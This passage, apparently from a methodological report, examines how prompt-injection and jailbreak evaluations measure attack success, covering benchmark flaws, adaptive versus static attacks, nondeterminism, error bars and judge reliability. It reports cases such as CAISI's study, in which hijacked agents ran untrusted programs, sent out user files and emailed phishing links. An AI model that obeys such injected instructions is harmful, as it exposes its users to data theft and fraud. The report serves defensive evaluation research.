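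The choice of user tasks also affects how often attacks succeed. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted user tasks by how much they leave open. A user can specify the action and all its details, specify the action but let the agent find the details in a document, or tell the agent to do whatever the document says. Attacks succeeded much more often in the last case. An evaluator who gives the email assistant only precise orders, such as "tell Dana the meeting is at three", will underestimate the risk to employees who write "deal with this email for me".

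*PIArena* (2026), a platform that runs many defences on many test sets, found that defences that work on one set often fail on others. A defence tested on only one set may have learned patterns specific to that set's authors.

### Dependence on wording

In many test requests, the user openly admits to committing a crime, which real attackers seldom do. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that AdvBench and HarmBench are full of phrases such as "without getting caught". They had a language model remove such giveaways from the requests while keeping the aim and the details. Across ten models, the average attack success rate on AdvBench was 3.86% before the rewording and 87.54% after it. On HarmBench, the average was 10.55% before and 79.10% after.

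The models were much better at refusing the original wording than the new one. It is less clear how much of the jump comes from removing the giveaways, because the rewriting could also move a request into a fictional setting such as a game world. That is itself a jailbreak technique, and Golchin and Wetter also use their method as a jailbreak. A language model judged whether the answers were still harmful and usable in the real world, and any mistakes it made on fictional requests would affect the second figure more than the first. Golchin and Wetter also work at Labelbox, a data vendor. A cleaner test would change only the wording, several times per request, and report how much the rate changes.

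They also found that more than 45% of AdvBench's requests are near-copies of another request in the set. With a looser threshold for similarity, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. Near-copies give one idea more weight in the overall score. Suppose that 160 of the firm's 200 emails were variations on the same invoice request. The attacks would succeed 20% of the time against a model that caught this request and fell for everything else, and 80% of the time against a model that did the reverse.

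### Ageing

Once a prompt set is public, developers may train on it, either deliberately or because it was in the text they collected. Chouldechova and colleagues describe an evaluator who runs the same benchmark on two versions of a system, unaware that the developer trained the second version on that benchmark. The comparison is invalid even though the evaluator followed the same procedure both times.

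A prompt set can also become a less valid test over time, even if nobody copies it. Bean and colleagues point out that when many researchers try to improve their results on the same benchmark, they end up keeping the methods that suit it. To try to prevent this, HarmBench prohibits developing methods on its 410 test requests, but anyone can download them, so the rule depends on good faith.

In security tests, the attacks become outdated, as do the goals. According to Kurakin and colleagues, the fixed attacks in the early injection benchmarks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. A buyer can now learn very little from a success rate near zero on those attacks. To find out whether a low rate reflects general resistance or familiarity with the set, an evaluator can write new items using the same method and compare the success rates. If the new items succeed far more often despite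 being no harder, the low rate on the original set probably reflects familiarity.

### CAISI's hijacking study

In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), technical staff at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) showed how much a fixed set of attacks can miss. They used AgentDojo to test an agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks.

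The evaluators first spent several days fixing bugs in the test cases and adding attacker goals that AgentDojo lacked. In the new cases, the attacker tried to make the agent download and run an untrusted program, send out all of the user's cloud files, or email a personalised phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent often complied with each of the three kinds of attack.

Next, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks against this model. They used only a random subset of the user tasks in the office workspace to develop the attacks, then tested them on workspace tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks. The new attacks also worked in the Slack, travel and banking environments.

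The testers had held back these tasks, so quirks of the tasks used for development can't explain the 81%. But the result comes from one model and one team of skilled attackers, and it doesn't show that the same attacks would work on another model. This version of Sonnet was much more robust than the previous one against the older attacks, but a buyer who took the 11% as the risk from a determined attacker would have greatly underestimated that risk.

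CAISI then looked at five attacker goals separately. They ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger, through running a malicious script, to stealing and deleting the user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but rates varied widely between goals. The malicious script often succeeded and could enable many further attacks. The file theft succeeded less often, but would do far more damage than the harmless email.

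When each attack was tried 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. It would have risen to nearly 100% if every attack had been equally likely to succeed and the attempts had been independent.

### Adaptive attacks on published defences

CAISI developed adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the system under test, whereas AgentDojo's default attacks are static, meaning they are fixed in advance. Many researchers used AgentDojo as a static test even though Debenedetti and colleagues, who built it, had warned against this because it is very easy to build a defence that stops any one known attack.

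Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For two defences that rely on extra instructions to the model, the success rate was as low as 1% with AgentDojo's static attacks and above 95% with an automated search. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, it rose from 2% to 96%.

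In a competition with over 500 participants, people did better still. On a selected subset of cases, they collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. A defence can therefore withstand an automated attack and still be breakable. The result compares the pooled efforts of a crowd with a single algorithm, so it doesn't show that a typical human attacker beats the search.

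Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. Their results refute claims of near-perfect protection, but they don't show that the defences are useless against the opportunistic attackers who make up much of a firm's threat model. Nasr and colleagues say that filters can still stop some unsophisticated attacks.

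Later work confirms the gap between static and adaptive results but finds some defences that resist adaptive attacks better. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences against an adaptive attacker that has a small budget and learns only whether its attacks succeed. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, the PIGuard filter blocked every static attack but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones. Progent, which restricts the actions an agent may take, kept the success rate of adaptive attacks low on the same agent.

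The newest models also do better, although the result depends on the attacker. In November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a team of 16 AI agents search for injections in each of 100 scenarios. They varied the model powering the agents. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the agents succeeded within 150 tries.

| Attacking model | Against Gemini 3.7 Flash | Against Gemini 3.8 Flash | Against Gemini 4 Argon |
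|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 18% | 23% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69% | 66% | 13% |

An evaluator with only the three weaker attackers would have concluded that Gemini 4 Argon was immune. With Argon itself as the attacker and up to 320 tries, the attack success rate against it reached 34%. These figures are for the models without the filters Google normally puts around them, so they don't show how often attacks would succeed against Google's products.

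### The cost of tailoring attacks

Adaptive testing is better evidence of how a system would fare against a determined attacker, but it makes systems harder to compare. If each system faces different attacks, a lower attack success rate may mean that the system is stronger or that the attacks on it were weaker. Nasr and colleagues warn that their success rates are not necessarily comparable across defences.

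Adaptive attacks on PIGuard succeeded 28.0% of the time in the study by Ma and colleagues and 71% of the time in the one by Nasr and colleagues, whose attacker could see the filter's confidence score. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a success rate of at most 50.0% for a group of defences that includes PIGuard and MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues found 96% for MetaSecAlign. These results could all be correct, because the attackers differed.

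A failed attack is especially hard to interpret. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a defence, describes an attempt to test it with an automated adaptive attack. The attacking program couldn't learn because it never received a signal that distinguished better attacks from worse ones, so the paper claims robustness only against static attacks. Other researchers often can't check such results by rerunning the attack. Kurakin and colleagues note that almost no adaptive attackers are available for testing new models, because their creators withhold the code or the attacking model for fear of misuse. Kurakin and colleagues tried one public attacker, which succeeded in only 2 of 80 scenarios.

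One remedy is to use the same attacker on both assistants but let it develop separate attacks for each. The firm's evaluator could give one attacking program the same information and 150 tries against each assistant, have it develop attacks on half of the tasks, and measure its success on the other half. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly argue that measuring toxic speech in Canada requires one definition but separate tests in English and French. Here the common definition would be the success rate that this attacker achieves with this budget. Developing attacks only against A and then running them on both assistants would be unfair to A. Even with equal budgets, the test may be harder on one assistant because the program may happen to include more tricks that work on it.

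Static attacks remain useful for checking that an update hasn't reintroduced an old vulnerability. A high success rate shows that the system is vulnerable, even if the attacks are old. Claiming that a system is resistant requires an adaptive test as well as a low success rate on static attacks.

### Public or private, equal or weighted

Publishing the test items lets other people find mistakes in them. Chouldechova and colleagues could show that most of the political requests were not clear violations only because Chu and colleagues had released them. Keeping the items private keeps them useful for longer, but outsiders then have to trust whoever holds them. Dziemian and colleagues compromise by publishing the test environment and a small sample of the attacks. They run the full set on request and plan quarterly updates. The choice is easier for a single firm, which doesn't need to convince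 outsiders. It can keep its 200 emails private and use a public set to compare its results with other people's.

The evaluator must also decide how much weight to give each item. A plain average gives every email equal weight, so the mix of emails determines the result. Suppose the 200 emails and the successes break down as follows, and the firm assigns a relative cost to each kind of loss.

| What the attacker wants | Emails | Successes against A | Successes against B | Cost of one success |
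|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invoice | 120 | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| A customer list | 60 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| A password | 20 | 5 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | 200 | 12 | 20 | |

If every attack counts equally, 6% succeed against A and 10% against B. If attacks are weighted by cost, the losses are 4 + 15 + 250 = 269 for A and 16 + 15 + 50 = 81 for B, so A's losses are more than three times B's. Both calculations are correct. The first estimates how often attacks succeed if real attackers want these things in the same proportions as in the test, and the second estimates how much harm the attacks do.

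Risk-based weights suit the firm's decision better, but they require someone to guess the costs, and they can make the result depend on a few tests. The evaluator should therefore publish the rate for each kind of goal alongside any weighted total, so that readers can apply their own costs. In this example the ranking depends on six stolen passwords in 40 runs, so the firm would benefit from testing more password emails before choosing B.

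## Random outputs and the number of runs

The firm's evaluator sent each of the 200 test emails once to each assistant. The 12 successes against A and 20 against B therefore depend partly on which emails the evaluator happened to write and partly on random variation in the models' replies. Repeating the runs with the same emails reduces only the effect of the variation in replies.

### Why the same prompt gives different outputs

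Setting a random seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws, should make a model's reply repeatable at any temperature above zero. Even at temperature zero, where there are no random draws, the same prompt can produce different replies.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the sum. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, 100.4 rounds to 100, and the next addition gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A language model computes the score of each token from a huge number of such sums. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply continues from different text.

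Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, shows that outputs vary at temperature zero mainly because the server's workload changes. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software splits up the sums differently for large and small batches. Users can't see how busy the server is, so the variation looks random to them. A common explanation is that a chip's parallel processors finish in a different order each time, but repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip gives exactly the same result every time.

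The lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The lab then switched to arithmetic routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical.

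Determinism slows the server. In the lab's speed test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the new routines, or 42 after some optimisation. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, found that such routines can cut a server's throughput by up to 74%. Their method instead keeps the shape of the batch fixed and recovers part of the loss. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), a whole batch of 11 requests slowed by 56% when only one of them needed a deterministic reply. The paper suggests that this may be why determinism is largely confined to debugging and verification. Even Zhao and colleagues guarantee determinism only on the same hardware and software, so a second lab with different chips could still get different replies.

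### Why repeatable replies are not enough

If the evaluator does get the same reply every time, running the prompt again adds no information. The model in the earlier example opens its reply with "Sure" 12% of the time at a temperature of 1, but always opens with "Sorry" at zero. A test at zero would record a refusal every time, while users of a product that runs at 1 would see the model start to comply about once in eight tries. Fixing the seed has a similar drawback, since the evaluator sees only one of the possible replies.

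Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Doing so removes randomness from the model's answers, but it can also increase the variance between questions and change the quantity being measured. In a hypothetical true/false test, the model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly across questions, from one third to certainty, so its average score is 67%. At temperature zero, the model gets every question right where its chance was above one half and every other question wrong. Its average score rises to 75%, and the variance between questions increases about fivefold.

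An evaluator who wants to know what users will encounter should test at the product's own settings. Deterministic outputs are still useful for debugging, because they let a developer check whether a code change altered a particular reply.

### How often verdicts change

Differences in wording between runs don't affect a success rate if the model refuses every time. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026, revised October 2026) measured how often the verdict changes between runs of the same request. Larsen sent 876 plain harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each request under 20 settings, made up of four temperatures with five seeds each. A judge model labelled the 70,080 responses as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

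Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label across the 20 settings. Even with the temperature fixed at zero, 5% to 12% changed label between seeds, compared with 13% to 24% at a temperature of 1.

Some of the label changes came from the judge. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave identical text under all five seeds for 154 requests, yet the judge gave mixed labels to 9 of them. At least 9 of this model's 81 label changes at that temperature were therefore judge errors, and the real number may be higher because the check works only when all five texts match. The same check on Llama 3.1 found 1 case in 643. The rate of change also depends on the number of labels. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of requests changed label, but this fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal.

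The instability was also concentrated in one topic. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and classed a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agreed. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of the 118 hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. People disagree about whether reproducing a copyrighted passage is harmful, so the models may have had no clear rule to follow. This part of the result is of little use to a firm worried about stolen invoices.

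Larsen recommends at least three runs per prompt, because a single label sometimes differs from the majority label. For Llama 3.1, single labels matched the majority 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. But the majority label is a poor standard for a security test. If an attack works on 8 of 20 tries, the majority label is "refusal", even though an attacker has about a 40% chance of success on each try.

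Changes in individual verdicts can also cancel out in the total. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) tested encoded harmful requests at temperature zero. Between runs, only 12% to 58% of the responses repeated exactly, and 1.0% to 4.3% of the verdicts changed. Changes in the two directions nearly balanced, but the study's measure of harm still moved by 0.01 to 0.06. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) ran 60 attack cases against an agent three times, and the overall success rate stayed fairly stable.

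Larsen tested small models, but large ones are inconsistent too. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 commercial models. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. If a share *p* of the runs succeeds, the task gets a consistency score of (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 when all runs agree and 0 when they split evenly. Average scores were low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The tasks were ordinary customer service and research jobs with no attacker, so the scores don't measure how often the outcome of an injection would change between runs.

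Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on the same research, explains that developers can find and fix the weak spots of an agent that always fails on the same tasks, but that failures are hard to predict when they occur on different tasks from run to run.

### More prompts or more runs

The same distinction determines how precise a success rate is. Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the chance that one attempt with prompt *i* succeeds. An evaluator draws *n* prompts at random, runs each one *k* times and averages the results. The variance of that average, meaning its expected squared distance from the true rate, can be built up in four steps:

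1. The chances *p<sub>i</sub>* differ from prompt to prompt. Their variance is the between-prompt variance, *σ<sub>b</sub>*².
2. A single run of prompt *i* gives 1 with probability *p<sub>i</sub>* and 0 otherwise, so its variance is *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*). The average of this over all prompts is the within-prompt variance, *σ<sub>w</sub>*².
3. Averaging *k* independent runs of a prompt divides the within-prompt variance by *k*. It does nothing to the between-prompt variance, because every run uses the same prompt.
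4. Averaging over *n* independent prompts divides both parts by *n*.

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{measured rate}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nk}$$

The square root of this variance is the standard error, which is roughly how far the measured rate typically lies from the true one.

Suppose 10.7% of hidden instructions work against model A 56% of the time, and the rest never work. The one-attempt success rate is then 6%, the between-prompt variance is 0.03 and the within-prompt variance is 0.0264.

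| Emails | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 1.7 points |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 1.3 points |
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 1.2 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.5 points |

An evaluator limited to 2,000 runs gets a much smaller standard error by running 2,000 emails once each than by running 200 emails ten times each. More repetitions cannot bring the standard error for 200 emails below 1.2 points, because the sample still contains only those 200 emails.

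Evaluators can easily make the error bars too small. One mistake is to treat ten runs of 200 emails as 2,000 independent tests, which gives a standard error of 0.5 points instead of 1.3. Another is to rerun the whole set several times and report how much the total varies. In the example, totals from single runs of the same 200 emails would typically vary by 1.1 points, which reflects only the within-prompt variation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises a prominent benchmark for using this kind of spread as its confidence interval.

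An evaluator who runs each prompt only once can still report error bars. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark of dual-use cyber risks, ran each model once and gave no error bars for that reason. It correctly argues that averaging over many tasks reduces the effect of any single random output. When each result is 0 or 1 and each prompt runs once, the two variances in the formula add up to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the overall rate. For model A this is 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564. Dividing by the 200 prompts and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.7 points.

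Separating within-prompt variance from between-prompt variance requires at least two runs per prompt. If prompt *i* succeeds with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, the first run fails and the second succeeds with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*), which is also the variance of a single run's outcome. The average within-prompt variance is therefore the two-attempt success rate minus the one-attempt rate. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) attacked coding agents four times per test case and reports success rates of 46.0% for one run, 51.0% for two and 55.0% for four. The within-prompt variance is about 0.05, out of a total of 0.46 × 0.54, or about 0.25. Repeating runs could therefore remove at most about a fifth of the variance in that benchmark, while adding test cases could remove much more.

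Repeated runs still make sense when new prompts take a lot of work to write, or when the evaluator needs *k*-attempt rates. They are also more useful for comparing models than for measuring a single model.

### The gap between A and B

Evaluators usually express uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, calculated so that 95% of such intervals would contain the true value if they repeated the whole evaluation many times. With enough data, it extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If the two models' results are independent, their variances add up, and the standard error of the difference is

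$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06 \times 0.94}{200} + \frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{200}} \approx 0.027$$

The interval for the 4-point difference therefore runs from about −1.3 to 9.3 points, so B could be considerably worse than A or slightly better. The test shows neither that A is safer nor that the two are equal.

This calculation does not account for both models having received the same emails. Some emails are probably more effective than others against any model, and comparing the models email by email removes this shared variation. Miller recommends such a paired analysis whenever two models answer the same questions.

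Suppose that 10 emails succeeded against both models. Then 2 succeeded only against A, 10 succeeded only against B, and 178 failed against both. The paired interval for the difference runs from about 0.7 to 7.3 percentage points, which excludes zero. In an exact calculation on the 12 emails that separated the models, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur about 4% of the time if the models were equally resistant. But if no email had succeeded against both models, the paired interval would run from −1.5 to 9.5 points. The totals of 12 and 20 are compatible with either case, so evaluators should publish the result for every prompt.

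Pairing also makes repeated runs more useful. It cancels the variation in prompt difficulty that the models share, but not the randomness in each model's replies, which often accounts for most of the remaining variation. Wang found this pattern across many benchmarks and pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by 11 points for an unpaired test to detect the difference at the usual 5% level. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and adding repeated runs reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data all come from tests of correct answers, so randomness may account for a different share of the variation in attacks.

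The evaluator can work out the required number of emails before starting. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *δ* at the 5% level, Miller's formula gives

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{V}{\delta^2}$$

where *V* is the variance of the difference on a single email. For a 4-point gap at these success rates, the firm needs about 720 emails if the models' results are unrelated. If they overlap as in the example with 10 shared successes, about 290 are enough. Either way, 200 was too few to rely on.

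Comparing more models makes it more likely that at least one difference will appear by chance. Six models form 15 pairs. If all six were equally good and the 15 tests were independent, there would be a 54% chance that at least one pair looked different at the 5% level. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six open models on 1,497 shared questions, using a single statistical model that accounts for both pairing and related questions. It concludes that claims about rankings need both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons.

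### Related prompts

These calculations all assume that the prompts are independent, which near-copies like those in AdvBench are not. Suppose the firm's 200 emails are 40 ideas in five wordings each. If the five wordings of each idea always succeed or fail together, the evaluator has only 40 independent tests, and the standard error for model A is 3.8 points instead of 1.7.

The wordings usually agree only some of the time. If each group has *m* prompts and the results within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With five wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the variance triples and the standard error becomes 2.9 points.

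Miller uses clustered standard errors for groups of unequal size, which add a term for every pair of questions in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, clustering raised the standard error of an Anthropic model's score from 0.44 to 1.34. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups alongside the number of questions, so the firm would report "200 emails, 40 ideas".

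### Rates near zero

The rule of 1.96 standard errors assumes that estimates follow a bell curve around the true rate, but this assumption fails when few attacks succeed. If one of 200 attacks succeeds, the interval runs from −0.5% to 1.5%, although a rate can't be negative. If none succeeds, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the true rate were known to be zero.

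Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Clustered standard errors were also unreliable in small samples. For independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which contains the true rates reasonably compatible with the observed count. For one success in 200, the Wilson interval runs from 0.1% to 2.8%. For model A's 12 successes, it runs from 3.5% to 10.2%, while the usual interval runs from 2.7% to 9.3%.

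When there are no successes at all, the evaluator can calculate an upper limit by hand. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that 200 independent tests all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>200</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 1.5\%$$

If the true success rate were above 1.5%, the chance of seeing zero successes would have been less than 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the upper limit on the rate after *n* tests with no successes is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If attackers send the firm 10,000 such emails a year, a rate of 1.5% would mean 150 successes. The firm would need about 3,000 independent tests with no successes to lower the limit to 0.1%.

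The tests have to be independent. Running one email 200 times sets a limit for that email only. If the 200 emails are different wordings of 40 ideas, and all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the limit rises from 1.5% to about 7%. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reran coding agents' solutions under restrictions to see whether any would now fail. In one group of solutions, which came from 25 tasks, none did. The upper limit on the failure rate was 4.95% if the solutions were independent. If only the tasks were independent, the upper limit on the share of tasks with a failure was 11.29%.

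### The fixed set and the population behind it

Whether the between-prompt variance belongs in the error bar depends on which kind of accuracy the evaluator wants to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to those.

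For benchmark accuracy, the choice of prompts is not a source of error, so the evaluator drops the between-prompt term from the formula. On the firm's 200 emails, the standard error for model A is then 1.1 points with one run per email, or 0.4 points with ten. For generalized accuracy, it is 1.7 points with one run and 1.3 with ten. The benchmark figures apply if the firm wants to know whether an update changed how A handles these 200 emails, and the generalized figures apply if it wants to know how A will handle other emails of the same kind. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

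Keller and colleagues recommend estimating generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, a technique that is common in other fields but that few AI evaluators use. In a simple version for attacks, the chance *p<sub>mi</sub>* that prompt *i* succeeds against model *m* follows

$$\ln\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = \beta_m + u_i, \qquad u_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. *β<sub>m</sub>* measures how vulnerable the model is, and *u<sub>i</sub>* measures how effective the prompt is against all the models. The statistical model treats the *u<sub>i</sub>* as random draws from a bell curve with variance *σ*², so it can also describe prompts that nobody wrote. The evaluator fits it to the results of all models and runs together, then averages the predicted chance of success over the whole curve.

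With *β<sub>m</sub>* at −4 and *σ* at 2, a prompt of middling effectiveness succeeds 1.8% of the time, but the average success rate over all prompts is about 6.8%, because a few very effective prompts raise it.

Keller and colleagues tried the method on 22 leading models and three question-and-answer benchmarks. It gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averages, but with narrower intervals. The method also separates the two kinds of variance. NIST describes two sets of reasoning problems, one about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments were logically valid, on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, but their scores varied more across the table questions.

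The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions that may not hold for attacks. If a filter blocks most test emails outright and lets a few through, a bell curve is a poor description of how effective the emails are. The evaluator can check the fit by comparing the curve with the results for individual emails. But even if the curve fits well, the test emails may not resemble those that attackers send, so a narrow interval doesn't make up for a badly chosen set.

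## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

A judge labeled 12 attacks against A and 20 against B as successful, and the calculations so far have treated every label as correct. If the judge makes mistakes, the true numbers could be higher or lower, and the ranking of the two models could change.

### What judges count as success

Evaluators use several kinds of judge, which look for different things.

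| Judge | What counts as a success | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | Any response without a listed phrase | Counts nonsense and changes of subject |
| Moderation classifier | Any harmful content | Ignores whether the response answers the request |
| Jailbreak classifier | A response that does what the request asked | May fail on responses unlike its training data |
| General model with a rubric | Whatever the written instructions specify | Verdicts depend on the model and the wording |
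| People | Whatever their instructions specify | Slow, expensive and not always in agreement |
| Check of the final state | A specified effect, such as a sent email | Misses effects that nobody specified |

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) explains that early jailbreak studies often counted a response as a success if it did not begin with a phrase from a list of known refusals. Checking a list takes almost no computation and always gives the same result for the same response, but it can greatly overcount or undercount successes. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that never succeeded against any model according to a phrase list, but succeeded up to 43% of the time according to another judge.

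HarmBench comes with a classifier, a model trained to assign labels, built from Llama 2 13B. It receives the request and the response, and predicts whether the response does what the request asked. A general model can do this without special training if it is given a rubric. JailbreakRadar's rubric, for example, requires a response to add something beyond repeating the prompt, to stay relevant, and either to provide some of the requested information or to express willingness to do so. A response that offers to help but gives very little can therefore count as a success. JADES, a more elaborate method, has a model split the request into weighted sub-questions and score the answer to each.

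Researchers usually check automated judges against people, who also disagree with one another. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), nine reviewers labelled the same 40 responses. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.88 on whether a response was unsafe, but only 0.54 and 0.63 on the two ratings used to reach that verdict.

With agents, an evaluator can often check what happened instead of interpreting what the agent wrote. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a paper on protecting agents, counts an attack as successful only if its required effect occurs, so an agent that only reads a malicious instruction has not been compromised. Model judges applied this criterion to records of what the agents did, and human auditors agreed with 94% of the verdicts in one sample and 98% in another. In every error the auditors found, the judge had reported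 a success when the effect had not occurred. A program that inspects the final state directly should avoid such errors, provided that someone has specified which effect it should check for.

### Willingness and usefulness

A model can agree to a harmful request and still give the attacker nothing of value. StrongREJECT, a judge published in 2024, made this distinction prominent. According to *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026), StrongREJECT's developers showed that many jailbreaks with high success rates were "empty", meaning that the models had stopped refusing but their answers contained little real content. StrongREJECT scores every refusal as zero. It rates other responses for how specific and convincing they are, and combines the ratings into a score between 0 and 1.

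Maple and colleagues score the two properties separately, each from 0 to 2. "Legitimization" measures whether a response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and "enablement" measures whether it gives the user practical help. For most topics, a 2 on either makes the response unsafe. A response that endorses a crime without explaining how to commit it therefore counts as much towards the final rate as one that condemns the crime but gives instructions, although only the instructions would help someone commit it.

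*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test. A response must pass three automated scores, for compliance, for relevance to the attacker's goal, and for how much of the expected harmful content it contains. Passing all three does not establish that the instructions would work, which would take an expert or an experiment. The appropriate test depends on the success criterion in the threat model. A provider that wants its model to refuse certain topics may care whether the model complied, while the email firm cares only whether data left the company.

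### Same responses, different rates

Gao compared four judges on 596 responses, about 45% of which people had labelled harmful. Gao's figures imply that the HarmBench classifier would label 53% harmful, because it caught nearly all the harmful responses but also flagged many harmless ones. They also imply that the other three judges, all small general models, would label 36%, 8% and 3% harmful. Gao did not tune the instructions given to these three models, so better wording might have improved their judgements.

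Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, had eight general models sort 900 responses into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The share labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%, depending on the model. On a second set of 900 responses, the judge Llama 3.1 8B labelled none as compliance, while a stronger reference judge labelled 128, yet the two agreed on 78.0% of the responses. Agreement was high because most responses were refusals. Labelling every response a refusal would have produced 71.6% agreement.

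The small models mostly labelled compliant responses as evasions. Many of the attacks asked for the harmful content as fiction or history, and the rubric listed fiction as a sign of evasion, so these judges apparently labelled responses by their style rather than their content. With the three smallest judges excluded, the highest compliance rate on the first set was about twice the lowest, rather than 25 times. Bin Safi recommends publishing how often each judge used each label, which takes no extra work and would have exposed the problem immediately.

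The choice of judge can matter even more if the attack uses the judge's feedback. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), the success rate of one attack ranged from 6% to 88% depending on which model judged it. But each judge's feedback also guided a separate run of the attack, so the attacks themselves may have differed in strength.

Some judges agree well with people. Mu tested six methods on two human-labelled sets. Five of the methods needed an underlying model, and all five used the same one. JADES matched the human labels 92.3% of the time on the first set and 95.2% on the second, while StrongREJECT matched them 89.5% and 93.0% of the time. JADES may have had an advantage on the first set, which came from its developers. The worst-performing method was still 85.5% accurate on the second set, but more than a third of the successes it reported were false, so accuracy alone is a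 poor guide to whether a success rate is right.

### How errors change the rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors better than accuracy does. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly flags. If *α* is the true success rate, a share *α* of attempts are real successes, of which the judge flags a fraction TPR. The remaining 1 − *α* are failures, of which it flags a fraction FPR. Adding the two gives the rate that the evaluator should expect to report:

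$$r = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

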